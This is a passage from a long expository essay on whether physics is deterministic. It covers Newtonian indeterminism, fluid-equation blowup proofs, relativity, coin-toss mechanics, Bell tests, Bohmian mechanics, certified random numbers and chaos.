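Up to the moment of escape, the starting state fixes what happens, so determinism doesn't obviously fail. But if the laws of mechanics permit a motion, they also permit its reverse. In the reverse of Xia's motion, five bodies rush in from infinity and settle into orbits at ordinary distances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such bodies by their usual name, "space invaders". A universe that is empty until noon could remain empty, or it could contain five bodies a moment after noon, and both histories obey Newton's laws. The two histories are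 the same until noon and then differ, which the standard definition of determinism forbids.

How much this matters is debatable. Newton's theory does not specify whether the escaped bodies have left the universe or ceased to exist, and Bishop asks whether the escape is a prediction of the theory or a sign that it has broken down. He thinks a finite universe would prevent the problem, since no body could then be infinitely far away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on this, because invaders' paths can be constructed in a finite space that closes up on itself, although nobody has shown that a reasonable mechanism could drive them. Real stars and planets have a size, so they would collide long before they had released unlimited energy.

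Collisions cause a simpler failure of determinism. Suppose three identical point particles approach one another in a plane at equal speeds, along lines 120 degrees apart, and meet at the same instant. Describing their motion afterwards takes six numbers, two components of velocity for each particle. Conservation of momentum supplies two equations and conservation of energy supplies one. The particles could bounce straight back, but the same pattern rotated by any angle also satisfies the conservation laws, and the theory has no further rule that fixes the angle.

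According to the encyclopedia entry, most failures of determinism in classical mechanics involve some mixture of infinite space, unlimited speed, continuity, point particles and infinitely strong fields. All of these are physically doubtful, but it is difficult to imagine any recognisable physics that excludes them all.

### Fluids

Classical mechanics has never dealt only with particles. Van Strien distinguishes the mass points of astronomy from rigid bodies and from continuous matter that can bend and flow, and observes that the famous declarations of determinism came from people who believed that everything consisted of points. The state of a continuous fluid is its velocity at every point in space, so it contains infinitely many numbers, and uniqueness is much harder to prove. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, the Navier–Stokes equations are

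∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* + ∇*p* = *ν*Δ*u*, with ∇·*u* = 0,

where *u* is the velocity, *p* the pressure and *ν* the viscosity, or internal friction. The first two terms are the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as the flow carries it along. The Euler equations are the same with *ν* = 0.

If the starting flow is smooth, the Euler equations have exactly one smooth solution for at least a short time, as has been known since the 1920s. In two dimensions the solution lasts forever. Until 2026, no one knew whether this was always true in three dimensions. By September, according to *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), the AI company OpenAI had constructed a smooth flow that breaks down after a finite time. In November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026) published another construction in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional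 Euler Equations*. In their flow the speed stays bounded, but the rate of rotation at one point becomes infinite. Around that point is a series of waves at smaller and smaller scales. Each wave starts out tiny and grows by drawing on the shear of the previous one. The growth periods shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, like the trips in Xia's arrangement. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the three worked with heavy AI assistance and that a version of the proof exists in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

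In September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a proof by one of its AI systems, again with a version in Lean, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even though viscosity tends to smooth the flow. The fluid begins at rest and a smooth external force stirs it. In November, Lei and Ren (2026) gave a shorter argument in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*. In their version, the speed at one point grows slightly faster than the inverse square root of the time remaining before the breakdown, while the total energy stays finite. They also showed that the force can be arbitrarily weak if the fluid is already moving.

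*On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026) reports that on 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a proof, made with Anthropic's model Claude, that the breakdown can happen with no force. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, the proof relies on a numerical calculation that the pair had not released by the following day. The same month, Cadiot, Ionescu and colleagues (2026) still listed the unforced case as open in the second part of a study of fluid flows with more than one future.

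A fluid's smooth solution is the only one until it breaks down. After that, the equations in their ordinary form have no solution, just as *x*′ = *x*² has none after *t* = 1. To continue past the breakdown, mathematicians use *weak* solutions, which satisfy the equations only in an averaged sense and so need not be smooth. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that weak solutions with finite energy exist for all time, but he could not prove that each starting flow has only one. If the start is smooth, Leray's solution coincides with the smooth one for as long as the smooth one lasts. A smooth start could therefore lead to two futures only after a breakdown, and the proofs of breakdown leave open whether two futures then follow.

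If the starting flow is rough, the Navier-Stokes equations can have several solutions. Hou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Nonuniqueness of Leray-Hopf solutions to the unforced incompressible 3D Navier-Stokes Equation*, gave a computer-assisted proof that one starting flow can lead to infinitely many of Leray's solutions. Cadiot and colleagues then found two such solutions with the same starting flow. Both are smooth at every later moment, and in both the fluid's energy falls by exactly the amount lost to friction.

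Cadiot and colleagues start with a flow whose speed rises without limit towards a single point. In one solution, the flow spreads from that point in a pattern that keeps its shape while its width grows in proportion to √*t*. This pattern is unstable. The size of a certain disturbance, relative to the pattern, grows roughly as *t* to the power 0.235. It is zero at the start and positive at every later time, so the disturbed flow is a second solution with the same beginning. The ball on Norton's dome leaves its resting path in a similar way. Cadiot and colleagues calculated the pattern and the disturbance approximately, then used computer arithmetic with guaranteed error bounds to prove that exact versions exist very close to these approximations.

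These flows are symmetrical about an axis and do not rotate around it, and any such flow that starts smooth stays smooth forever. The roughness of the start must therefore cause the second solution. That roughness also limits what the result implies about water or air, in which the speed is never infinite. *Sharp non-uniqueness for the Navier-Stokes equations in scaling critical spaces* (2026) gives a condition that serves much the same purpose for fluids as Lipschitz's does for particles. Leray's solutions are unique if a suitable average of their speed over space and time is finite. The solutions that Cadiot and colleagues found narrowly fail to meet this condition.

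### Relativity

Determinism faces fewer problems in special relativity, Einstein's theory of space and time without gravity, than in Newton's mechanics. Nothing can travel faster than light, so no body can arrive from infinity in a finite time. Spacetime is also a fixed background that cannot develop faults. Mathematicians have proved that, in the absence of electric charges, the state of light and other electromagnetic fields throughout space at one time determines their state at every other time. Bishop warns that it is much less clear whether determinism holds once the theory includes charges or particles that attract one another by gravity. The speed limit would not rule out a force like √*r* either, since the ball on the dome starts from rest.

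In general relativity, matter curves spacetime, and the curvature can grow until Einstein's equations no longer apply. Places where this happens are called *singularities*. They threaten determinism more seriously than the hole argument does, because nobody could tell that argument's rival futures apart. The simplest kind of black hole has a singularity at its centre, surrounded by an event horizon, a surface from inside which nothing can escape. The singularity therefore cannot affect anyone outside, and the outside world can remain deterministic.

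In some spacetimes, the state of all space at one time determines everything else. In others, it determines events only up to a boundary called the *Cauchy horizon*, beyond which Einstein's equations allow more than one continuation. Some models of black holes have a Cauchy horizon inside the event horizon. In these models, the earlier state of the universe doesn't determine what a traveller would find after crossing the Cauchy horizon.

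A *naked* singularity, with no event horizon around it, would be worse for determinism, because anything might come out of it without warning. Some spacetimes with naked singularities are still deterministic, however. White holes, the time-reverse of black holes, have technically naked singularities, yet in most models of them the state of all space at some moment determines everything else. Some other threats to determinism are artificial. If everything after a certain date is deleted from a well-behaved solution of Einstein's equations, what remains still satisfies the equations, although nothing in it indicates beforehand that it will end. Requiring spacetime to be as large as possible rules out this example.

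Physicists have hoped to prove that naked singularities never form in nature. *Cosmic censorship* is the hypothesis that, under reasonable physical assumptions, a collapsing star always hides its singularity behind an event horizon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody had proved a general and convincing version as of about 2023. A proof would protect determinism outside black holes but would not remove the Cauchy horizons inside them.

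### From the equations to nature

The mathematician Joseph Bertrand, reviewing Boussinesq in 1878, called him "fearlessly confident in the formulas". Bertrand reasoned that if the equations allow two paths and nature can follow only one, the equations are not exactly nature's laws. He suggested that real forces act in a rapid series of separate impulses. The smooth equations would then differ from the truth only as much as a circle differs from a polygon with a hundred million sides, but that difference would be enough to remove the second path.

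Boussinesq saw no reason to believe in these hidden differences, yet he too thought that quantities extremely close together might be physically the same. This would help his theory by making its special cases less improbable, since near misses would count as exact hits. But he conceded in a footnote that a tiny push would then be the same as no push, and his theory would lose its one advantage over its rivals.

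Bertrand assumed that nature follows a single path, which is the point in question. But he was right that a gap between equations and nature weakens any inference from one to the other. Newton's mechanics is false at the scale of atoms. The fluid equations treat a substance made of molecules as continuous, so they must fail before a whirl shrinks to nothing. General relativity leaves out quantum effects, which physicists expect to matter near a singularity. A proof that one of these theories allows several solutions, or only one, therefore does not show that the world has the same number of possible futures. The exceptions do refute the assumption that a system must have a single future simply because it obeys Newton's laws.

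Observation may not settle the question either. Van Kampen's copied world was one reason to think so, and Werndl gives a more realistic example. She uses the equation for the fish in the pond, rescaled so that its values run from 0 to 30 degrees, as a deterministic rule for the daily temperature in London.

If a thermometer shows only which of eight bands the temperature is in, an observer will find that each band is followed by one of two bands, sometimes including itself, each with a probability of one half. A truly random process with those probabilities would produce the same statistics. For this rule and for several Newtonian systems, a random model can match the deterministic one at any level of precision. Werndl holds that observers who could refine their measurements without limit would no longer face a choice between the two models, but real observers are limited by their instruments.

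## Laboratory tests of whether nature is random

If nature is deterministic, two systems that start in exactly the same state must behave the same way afterward. Experimenters can't make two states exactly alike, but they can make them nearly alike and see whether the results agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions everyday machines as evidence of this kind. A computer starts up in the same way each time, and a lamp comes on the same few microseconds after the switch closes. Coins are a more interesting case because people use them as a source of chance.

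### Coins

The statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a mechanical coin flipper. A coin that left the machine in exactly the same way each time also landed the same way, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004). *Dynamical Bias in the Coin Toss* (2007), by Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery, explains why tosses by hand vary.

They built on a simpler calculation that Joseph Keller published in 1986. *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* (Mahadevan and Yong, 2011) summarises it. Keller's coin has no thickness, spins end over end, meets no air resistance and lands without bouncing. If it leaves the hand heads up with upward speed *u* and spin *ω*, it stays in the air for a time 2*u*/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and turns through an angle 2*uω*/*g*. It lands heads if the cosine of that angle is positive. According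 to Science News, a typical toss lasts half a second and the coin's rim moves at about 3 metres per second. For a coin 24 millimetres across, this is about 40 turns per second, or 20 turns in all. One extra turn per second, a change of one part in forty, adds half a turn and reverses the result, so a machine can toss consistently enough to repeat a result but a person can't.

When a coin's launch speed is plotted against its spin, heads and tails form alternating bands that get thinner as the toss gets more vigorous. One person's tosses scatter across many bands and cover heads and tails about equally, so about half land heads whatever the exact scatter. Werndl explains a wheel of fortune the same way in a handbook article and calls this reasoning the method of arbitrary functions. It shows how deterministic laws can produce stable frequencies, which Werndl regards as real features of the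 wheel and of how people spin it, not just as measures of ignorance.

Real coins also wobble, and a wobbling coin spends more of its flight with the starting side up. From films of tosses, Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery estimated that a coin lands on the side it started on about 51 per cent of the time. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, tested this with 350,757 tosses by 48 people, using 44 kinds of coin. The coins landed on the starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8 per cent, give or take about 0.2 points. They landed heads 50.0 per cent of the time. Each person's same-side rate varied, from 48.7 to 60.1 per cent, and the bias shrank as people practised, perhaps because their tosses wobbled less. Someone who bet on the starting side a thousand times could expect to win about 15 more bets than they lost.

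Mechanics predicts people's coin tosses slightly better than assuming even odds does, and it predicts a machine's tosses almost perfectly. This is good evidence that coin tosses seem random mostly because we don't know exactly how the coin was launched. It is weaker evidence that nature as a whole is deterministic, because people who believe in objective chance also expect large objects to behave repeatably. In their view, random events among the atoms average out, although in chaotic systems quantum uncertainty can grow to a visible size. If a repeated experiment gives a different result, a determinist can always attribute it to some small difference in the starting state.

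### Two theories for the same data

In *The Transcendental Character of Determinism*, the philosopher Suppes (1993) argued that for some systems, no amount of data could show whether they are deterministic or random. He relied on theorems by the mathematician Donald Ornstein about systems such as a billiard ball on a table with a rounded obstacle. The ball obeys Newton's laws, but each bounce off the obstacle magnifies small differences in its direction. Ornstein proved that a random process can match such motion to any chosen accuracy. The process jumps between a finite number of states, and the probabilities for its next jump depend only on its present state. Suppes concluded that neither determinists nor their opponents need fear that their view will be refuted.

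He also described a deterministic system whose behaviour can look random. Two equal stars circle each other in elongated orbits while a tiny third body moves up and down a line through the centre, at right angles to their plane. The times between the third body's successive crossings of the plane, each counted in whole time units, form a list. For suitable orbits, any endless list of whole numbers above a certain minimum can be produced by some possible motion. One starting position and speed would reproduce a random series of coin tosses, and another would encode the books of the Library of Congress. Because Newton's laws allow all these lists, a record of the crossings alone could not show that the bodies followed those laws.

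Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, proved more general results. One of her examples is the baker's system, which moves a point around a square. Each step stretches the square to twice its length and half its height, cuts it in two and puts the right half on top of the left, much as a baker works dough. If *x* is the point's distance from the left edge, each step doubles *x* and drops any whole part, as in Bernoulli's shift. An observer who sees only whether the point is in the left or right half gets a sequence with exactly the statistics of a fair coin.

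Suppose a better instrument shows the observer which of four vertical strips the point is in. The observer can then read two binary digits of *x* and predict which half the point will be in next, so the coin model fails. But a new random model fits the new data, in which each strip leads to one of two strips with equal probability. With ten digits the observer can predict the next nine halves, and a random model with 1,024 strips still fits. As with the London temperatures, there is a matching random model at every level of precision. Conversely, Werndl proved that for every random process there is a deterministic system that gives the same predictions, although for some processes that system may be no more natural than a hidden script.

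The philosopher John Winnie objected to Suppes's conclusion because finer observation can reveal the difference between a deterministic process and a random one. In the encyclopedia's billiard-table example, someone who notes every 30 seconds which quarter of the table the ball is in will record an apparently random sequence. If they divide the table into two-centimetre squares and look every tenth of a second, the ball's path becomes obvious. Werndl agrees that unlimited refinement would settle the choice between the models, but adds that it could favour the random one if closer observation stopped revealing new states.

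For observers with limited instruments, she uses a different argument. Data about planets indirectly support Galileo's theory of falling bodies, because Newton's theory explains both. In the same way, the success of Newton's laws elsewhere supports a Newtonian model of the billiard table, but not a random model built to copy it. This is a good reason to prefer the Newtonian model for billiards, but it cannot show that the world is fundamentally deterministic, because the support is only as good as the general theory, and Newton's theory fails for atoms. Van Kampen (1991), in *Determinism and predictability*, concluded more drastically that determinism has no real content and that only the predictability of particular phenomena is worth studying.

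### Classical physics without exact numbers

The physicists Flavio Del Santo and Nicolas Gisin proposed a random version of classical physics. In *Indeterminism, causality and information*, Del Santo (2021) argues that Newton's equations are deterministic only if every quantity has an exact value, to infinitely many digits. He adapts an example from the physicist Max Born, in which a particle bounces back and forth in a box of length *l*. Its position is initially exact, but its velocity is indefinite by a small amount Δ*v*. After a time *t* its position is indefinite by *t*Δ*v*, and after *l*/Δ*v* it could be anywhere in the box. In a one-metre box with an indefiniteness of a millionth of a metre per second, this takes about eleven and a half days.

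Del Santo and Gisin suggest that the distant digits of a quantity do not yet have values, and take on random values as time passes and those digits begin to matter. The equations of motion stay the same. In support, Del Santo points out that almost every real number has endless digits that no finite program could generate, and he doubts that a finite region of space can hold that much information.

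Van der Lugt (2020), in *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics*, explains why no measurement could distinguish deterministic classical physics from a random version in which a digit gets a value only when it starts to matter. Suppose the hundredth digit of a double pendulum's starting angle has no effect yet. Measuring the digit to find out whether it already has a value would make it matter, so in the random version it would get a value then. Both versions therefore predict the same data. He also sees a problem with the random version, because nobody has said exactly when a digit starts to matter. If the answer involves measurement, classical physics would have a puzzle that had seemed unique to quantum theory. He thinks the usual arguments from infinite information are wrong or at least incomplete.

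Even if the information argument succeeds, it does not by itself establish randomness. The world with states A, B and C holds very little information, yet it is deterministic under the cyclic rule. The randomness in Del Santo and Gisin's theory comes from the added assumption that new digits appear by chance. Their proposal still shows that the success of Newton's equations does not prove determinism. Whether the new digits already exist or appear by chance makes no difference to a forecaster, because nobody has measured them.

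### Where probability enters quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics has a deterministic part. The Schrödinger equation,

*iħ* d|*ψ*⟩/d*t* = *H*|*ψ*⟩,

gives the rate of change of the quantum state |*ψ*⟩, where *H* represents the system's energy and *ħ* is a constant of nature. Murthy and Usha Devi (2026), in *Causality, determinism and predictability*, point out that an isolated system's state at one time fixes its state at every later time. Two states that start close together also stay exactly as close, so in this respect the equation is better behaved than chaotic mechanics.

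Probability enters quantum theory through the results of measurements. Physicists write the state as a sum of parts, one for each possible result, with a coefficient *c*ₙ for result *n*. The *Born rule* says that the probability of result *n* is |*c*ₙ|². For a photon that meets a polarising filter at an angle *θ* to its own polarisation, the coefficient for passing through is cos *θ*, so at 30 degrees the probability is three quarters. If physicists prepare a thousand photons in the same state, as precisely as the theory allows, about 750 will pass. In the textbook theory, nothing distinguishes these photons beforehand from the other 250. After the measurement, the state jumps, or *collapses*, to the part that matches the result.

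The photons might still differ in some property that the quantum state leaves out, called a *hidden variable*. If hidden variables determined which photons pass, the Born rule's probabilities would reflect our ignorance of them, as the probability of one half does for a coin toss. Repeating the experiment cannot show whether hidden variables exist, but in 1964 the physicist John Bell found that experiments on pairs of particles can test a large class of hidden-variable theories.

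### Bell's inequality

Most experimenters use the version that John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969, called CHSH after their initials. A source sends one particle of each pair to laboratory A and the other to laboratory B. Laboratory A measures its particle in one of two ways, *a* or *a*′, and B uses *b* or *b*′. Every result is +1 or −1.

Suppose that each pair carries hidden variables that fix all the results in advance, and that the choice of measurement in one laboratory cannot affect the result in the other. Each pair then has four definite numbers, *A*, *A*′, *B* and *B*′, although the laboratories can reveal only one each. Consider the quantity

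*AB* + *AB*′ + *A*′*B* − *A*′*B*′ = *A*(*B* + *B*′) + *A*′(*B* − *B*′).

If *B* and *B*′ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first is zero and the second is 2 or −2. The total is therefore always 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. Let *E*(*a*,*b*) be the average product of the results when the laboratories choose *a* and *b*. Provided that the choices are independent of the hidden variables,

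*S* = *E*(*a*,*b*) + *E*(*a*,*b*′) + *E*(*a*′,*b*) − *E*(*a*′,*b*′) ≤ 2.

The limit is the same if the hidden variables determine only the probability of each result. Each number in the formula is then an average between −1 and 1, and the total cannot go outside the range it has when every number is either −1 or 1.

Quantum theory predicts a larger value for *entangled* particles, which have a joint state but no complete states of their own. For one entangled state of two photons, the average product of the results is cos 2*θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the two filters. If A uses 0 and 45 degrees and B uses 22.5 and −22.5 degrees, three of the pairs of filters are 22.5 degrees apart and give 1/√2. The fourth pair, *a*′ and *b*′, is 67.5 degrees apart and gives −1/√2. The formula subtracts this fourth term, so *S* = 4/√2 = 2√2, or about 2.83. Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that no quantum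 state can give a larger value.

### The experiments

Early tests agreed with quantum theory but had loopholes. If the laboratories were close together, a signal could in theory pass between them during a measurement. If the detectors missed many particles, those they caught might not be typical.

Hensen, Bernien and colleagues, in *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation using electron spins separated by 1.3 kilometres* (2015), closed the detection and locality loopholes in a single experiment. They used the spins of single electrons in two diamonds on opposite sides of the university campus in Delft. Each electron emitted a photon entangled with its spin, and the two photons met at a third station between them. A particular pattern of detector clicks there signalled that the distant spins had become entangled. A trial counted only if this signal occurred, and every such trial gave a result,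 so lost photons could not bias the data. At each diamond, a fast generator picked the measurement at random, and the electronics recorded the result within about 4.2 microseconds, slightly less than light needs to travel between the diamonds. The signal occurred about once an hour. In 245 trials, they measured *S* = 2.42, with a standard error of 0.20. They calculated that a theory of the kind Bell excluded had at most a 3.9 per cent chance of producing a result at least this strong.

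Later that year, teams in Vienna and in Boulder, Colorado, reported tests with photons that reduced this chance to less than one in a million. Storz, Schär and colleagues, in *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits* (2023), used two superconducting circuits in Zurich, joined by a 30-metre tube cooled almost to absolute zero. Their value of *S* was lower, at 2.0747, but the standard error was only 0.0033 because they ran more than a million trials. The chance of a local theory producing a value at least this high was below 1 in 10¹⁰⁸. Other experimenters have measured values within a thousandth of 2√2 by leaving some loopholes open. Together, these results make it very hard to attribute the violations to chance or poor detectors.

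The derivation also assumes that the choices of measurement are independent of the hidden variables. Rauch, Handsteiner and colleagues, in *Cosmic Bell test using random measurement settings from high-redshift quasars* (2018), used the colour of light from distant galaxies to choose the measurements. Anything that had arranged the choices in advance would have had to act at least 7.8 billion years ago. The photons still exceeded Bell's limit, although the researchers had to assume that the detected photons were typical.

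### What the tests leave open

The tests rule out theories in which influences travel no faster than light, each measurement has a single result, and the choices of measurement are independent of the hidden variables. They don't rule out determinism, because a deterministic theory can violate any one of these conditions. Suppes also thought that quantum mechanics doesn't provide a conclusive argument for indeterminism.

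*Superdeterminism* drops the assumption that the choice of measurements is independent of the hidden variables. In such a theory, events in the distant past set both, in just the way that makes *S* exceed 2. No experiment can exclude a connection that goes back to the Big Bang. The usual objection is that the same reasoning could explain away any controlled experiment. If a drug trial found a benefit, someone could say that the coin used to assign patients gave the drug to those who would have recovered anyway. A superdeterministic theory would need to explain why the connection appears in Bell tests but not in drug trials.

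In the *many-worlds* interpretation, the Schrödinger equation always holds and the state never collapses, so a measurement leads to a state with one branch for each result, and an observer in each branch sees that result. The theory is deterministic, but even someone who knew the whole future state could not use it to predict "I will see +1", because some observers will see +1 and others will see −1. Supporters disagree about how to derive the Born rule, but they accept it for making predictions.

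*Collapse theories* keep objective chance and treat collapse as a physical process. GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed the best-known version in 1986. In it, each particle's state shrinks to a small region at random, about once in several hundred million years. A single atom almost never does this, but a pointer on a measuring device contains so many particles that it settles into one position almost at once. Unlike the other proposals, these theories predict slightly different results from ordinary quantum mechanics, such as faint extra radiation, so experiments could confirm or refute them.

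### Bohmian mechanics

The remaining option is to let distant things affect one another at once. Louis de Broglie proposed such a theory in the 1920s and David Bohm developed it in 1952. This is the theory that Allori and Bricmont defend, usually called *Bohmian mechanics*. The complete state of a system is its wave function Ψ together with the actual positions of its particles. Ψ obeys the Schrödinger equation and never collapses. A second law gives the velocity of particle *k*:

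d*X*ₖ/d*t* = (*ħ*/*m*ₖ) Im(∇ₖΨ/Ψ),

where *m*ₖ is its mass, ∇ₖΨ describes how Ψ changes from place to place for that particle, and Im picks out the imaginary part. The formula uses the present positions of all the particles, so a change near one of them can affect another at any distance. This is how the theory escapes Bell's limit. Both laws are deterministic.

In an experiment on an electron's spin, a magnet splits the electron's wave into an upper and a lower part, and a detector finds the electron in one of them. In ordinary quantum mechanics, each result has a probability of one half, and nothing determines which one occurs. In the simplest Bohmian description, the electron's starting position determines the result. Because paths cannot cross, an electron that starts in the upper half of the incoming wave goes up, and one that starts in the lower half goes down.

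A physicist can't predict the result by first checking which half of the wave the electron is in, because the check is an interaction that changes the wave guiding the electron. If the electron is in the upper half, the wave that guides it from then on is only as wide as that half. When this narrower wave reaches the magnet, it splits too, and the electron goes up only if it is in the upper half of the narrower wave. The physicist doesn't know whether it is, so the probability is still one half. A finer check makes the wave narrower still but doesn't change the probability.

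A general argument shows that no cleverer check will help. It rests on *quantum equilibrium*, the assumption that the probability of a particular arrangement of particles is |Ψ|². If this is true at one time, the two laws keep it true at all later times. The world consists of the electron, at position *x*, and everything else, at positions *y*. Everything else includes the physicist's brain, notes and computers, so its actual arrangement *Y* contains every record of every measurement. By the ordinary rule for conditional probability, the probability of finding the electron at *x*, given *Y*, is proportional to |Ψ(*x*,*Y*)|². This is the Born rule for the wave that guides the electron. Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì published the argument in 1992 and called the result "absolute uncertainty".

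Allori and Bricmont compare the situation to a thermometer, which can measure a patient's temperature only because it starts out of equilibrium with the patient. If everything is in quantum equilibrium, nothing out of equilibrium is left to serve as a better instrument. Laplace's demon could still know the particles' positions because it needs no instrument.

Bohmian mechanics is a counterexample to the claim that a mind with the right theory could predict anything deterministic. A physicist in a Bohmian world who knew both laws and had unlimited computing power would still give each result of the electron's spin measurement a probability of one half. So would any machine that stores its records in the positions of particles. The counterexample holds even if the theory isn't true of our world, because a consistent theory that is deterministic but unpredictable from within is enough to show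 that determinism alone doesn't imply that anyone can make the prediction.

Many physicists dislike Bohmian mechanics because its instantaneous influences are hard to reconcile with relativity and its particle positions add no new predictions. The theory matches standard quantum predictions only in quantum equilibrium, where particle positions are distributed according to the Born rule. Antony Valentini has suggested that the early universe was out of equilibrium and that some particles might still be. Someone with such particles could predict outcomes more accurately than the Born rule allows and send signals faster than light, but nobody has found any.

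### Whether any theory could predict better

Unlike Bohmian mechanics, a future theory might contain hidden variables whose values people could learn. Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner argued in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power* (2011) that no such theory is possible if quantum theory's predictions are correct and experimenters can choose their measurements freely.

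The core of their proof extends Bell's argument from two measurements in each laboratory to *N*. The 2*N* filter angles form a chain that alternates between A and B. Each angle is a small step from the next, and the last is nearly at right angles to the first. For entangled photons, measurements at neighbouring angles give different results with a probability of only sin²(π/4*N*). Measurements at the first and last angles agree with that same small probability, so they almost always differ.

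Suppose now that some extra information gives the first measurement a probability *p* of the result +1. The second measurement's probability of +1 must be close to *p*, because the two results rarely differ. The third must be close to the second, and so on to the end of the chain. But the last result is almost always the opposite of the first, so its probability of +1 must also be close to 1 − *p*. The gap between *p* and 1 − *p* therefore cannot exceed the sum of all the small probabilities, which gives, on average,

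*p* ≤ 1/2 + *N* sin²(π/4*N*).

This limits a forecaster to being right at most 79 per cent of the time for *N* = 2, 56 per cent for *N* = 10 and 50.6 per cent for *N* = 100. Since quantum theory makes correct predictions for every *N*, the extra information must be useless. Colbeck and Renner then extended the result from these photons to other quantum measurements.

Bohmian mechanics seems to contradict the theorem, because its particle positions would predict every result. It avoids the conclusion by breaking the proof's assumption that *p* is the same whichever measurement the other laboratory chooses. In Bohmian mechanics, once the positions are given, the result in one laboratory can depend on the choice in the other. Colbeck and Renner derived the assumption from their definition of a free choice, which requires the choice to be independent of everything outside its future, as relativity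 defines the future. Ghirardi and Raffaele Romano replied in 2013 that this is much more than people usually mean by free choice. Bohmian experimenters can choose as they like, and the condition fails because of the influence between the laboratories. Gijs Leegwater later proved a version of the theorem that states the condition separately.

The critics are right that the theorem doesn't exclude deterministic hidden variables, but it is stronger as a limit on forecasts. If people in laboratory A could learn the extra information before each measurement, and it made their results depend on B's choice, they could work out that choice from their results. People in laboratory B could then use this to send them messages faster than light. If such messages are impossible, no information available in advance can improve on the Born rule for these measurements.

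### Certified random numbers

The same reasoning lets engineers produce numbers that nobody could have predicted, even if they don't trust the device that makes them. For *N* = 2, the chain argument becomes a limit that depends only on the measured value of *S*:

*p* ≤ 3/2 − *S*/4.

If *S* is 2, an eavesdropper could guess every result with certainty, because the results could all come from a list that the manufacturer stored in the device. Any higher value proves that some of the results were unpredictable, provided that the two halves of the device could not communicate and the manufacturer could not foresee the choices of measurement. With the Zurich value of 2.0747, an eavesdropper could guess each result with up to 98 per cent accuracy. Each trial therefore produces little randomness, but a mathematical procedure can condense the randomness from a million trials into a short string of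 almost perfectly random bits.

Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues built a public random-number service in Colorado, described in *Traceable random numbers from a non-local quantum advantage* (2025). The system runs a loophole-free Bell test on entangled photons, and each successful run produces 512 random bits. Several organisations keep linked records of each step so that none of them can alter the output unnoticed. In its first 40 days, the system succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts.

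In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2025), Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues sent randomly chosen problems over the internet to a quantum computer with 56 quantum bits, which had to return samples within seconds. They checked a selection of the answers on supercomputers and certified 71,313 bits of randomness. The certificate assumes that no ordinary computer could have faked the answers in the time allowed. Unlike the Colorado system's guarantee, it would no longer hold if someone found a much faster way to simulate the quantum computer.

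The Colorado certificate does not depend on anyone's computing power. But it does not establish objective chance, because the bits would be just as unpredictable in a Bohmian world, where the particles' starting positions determine every bit.

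## How far ahead chaotic systems can be predicted

Many forecasts fail long before quantum randomness matters. One important reason is chaos, in which small errors in the starting data grow exponentially. Even someone who knows the laws exactly can forecast a chaotic system only for a limited time if the data are slightly inaccurate. That time depends strongly on how fast the errors grow and only weakly on how accurate the data are.

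### From Poincaré to Lorenz

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell pointed out in 1873 that nobody meets exactly the same situation twice. A science is therefore useful only if similar causes have similar effects. Caprara and Vulpiani quote his warning that this condition holds only for some phenomena. In these, a small error in the data leads to a small error in the result, but in others the motion is unstable.

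Henri Poincaré found instability in astronomy, the science that had made determinism look so successful. Two bodies that attract each other by gravity follow simple curves. With three, energy, momentum and a few other quantities stay constant, but Poincaré showed that these are too few to reduce the motion to simple parts, and that orbits that start very close together can soon separate. Such chaos can be temporary. Shukla (2026), in *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography*, gives an example with masses of 3, 4 and 5 units, released from rest at the corners of a right-angled triangle. They swing past one another in no evident pattern until the two heavier bodies throw out the lightest and settle into a regular orbit around each other.

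Computers made such motion much easier to study. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from a printout that gave each number to three decimal places instead of six. The new run followed the old one for a while and then became completely different. In 1963 he published a much simpler example, three equations for a fluid heated from below:

*x*′ = 10(*y* − *x*), *y*′ = *x*(28 − *z*) − *y*, *z*′ = *xy* − (8/3)*z*.

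Here *x* measures how fast the fluid circulates, and *y* and *z* describe its temperature differences. The solution loops around two centres, switching between them irregularly. The name "butterfly effect" comes from the title of a talk Lorenz gave in 1972 about whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. According to Shukla, the organiser Philip Merilees wrote the title, and Lorenz's own example had been a sea gull.

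Chaos requires both exponential growth of errors and motion that stays within limits. Small errors grow exponentially for a ball near the top of an ordinary rounded dome, but its motion isn't chaotic because it rolls away and never returns. In a chaotic system, paths that have separated must fold back among the others to stay within the limits, as they do in the baker's system.

### The prediction horizon

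The *Lyapunov exponent*, written λ, is the average rate at which small errors grow in a chaotic system. If the starting error is *δ*₀, the error after a time *t* is roughly

*δ*(*t*) ≈ *δ*₀e^(λ*t*).

This is true only while the error is small, because the system limits how far apart two states can get. Mathematicians therefore define λ by letting the starting error shrink to zero before averaging the error's growth rate over a long time.

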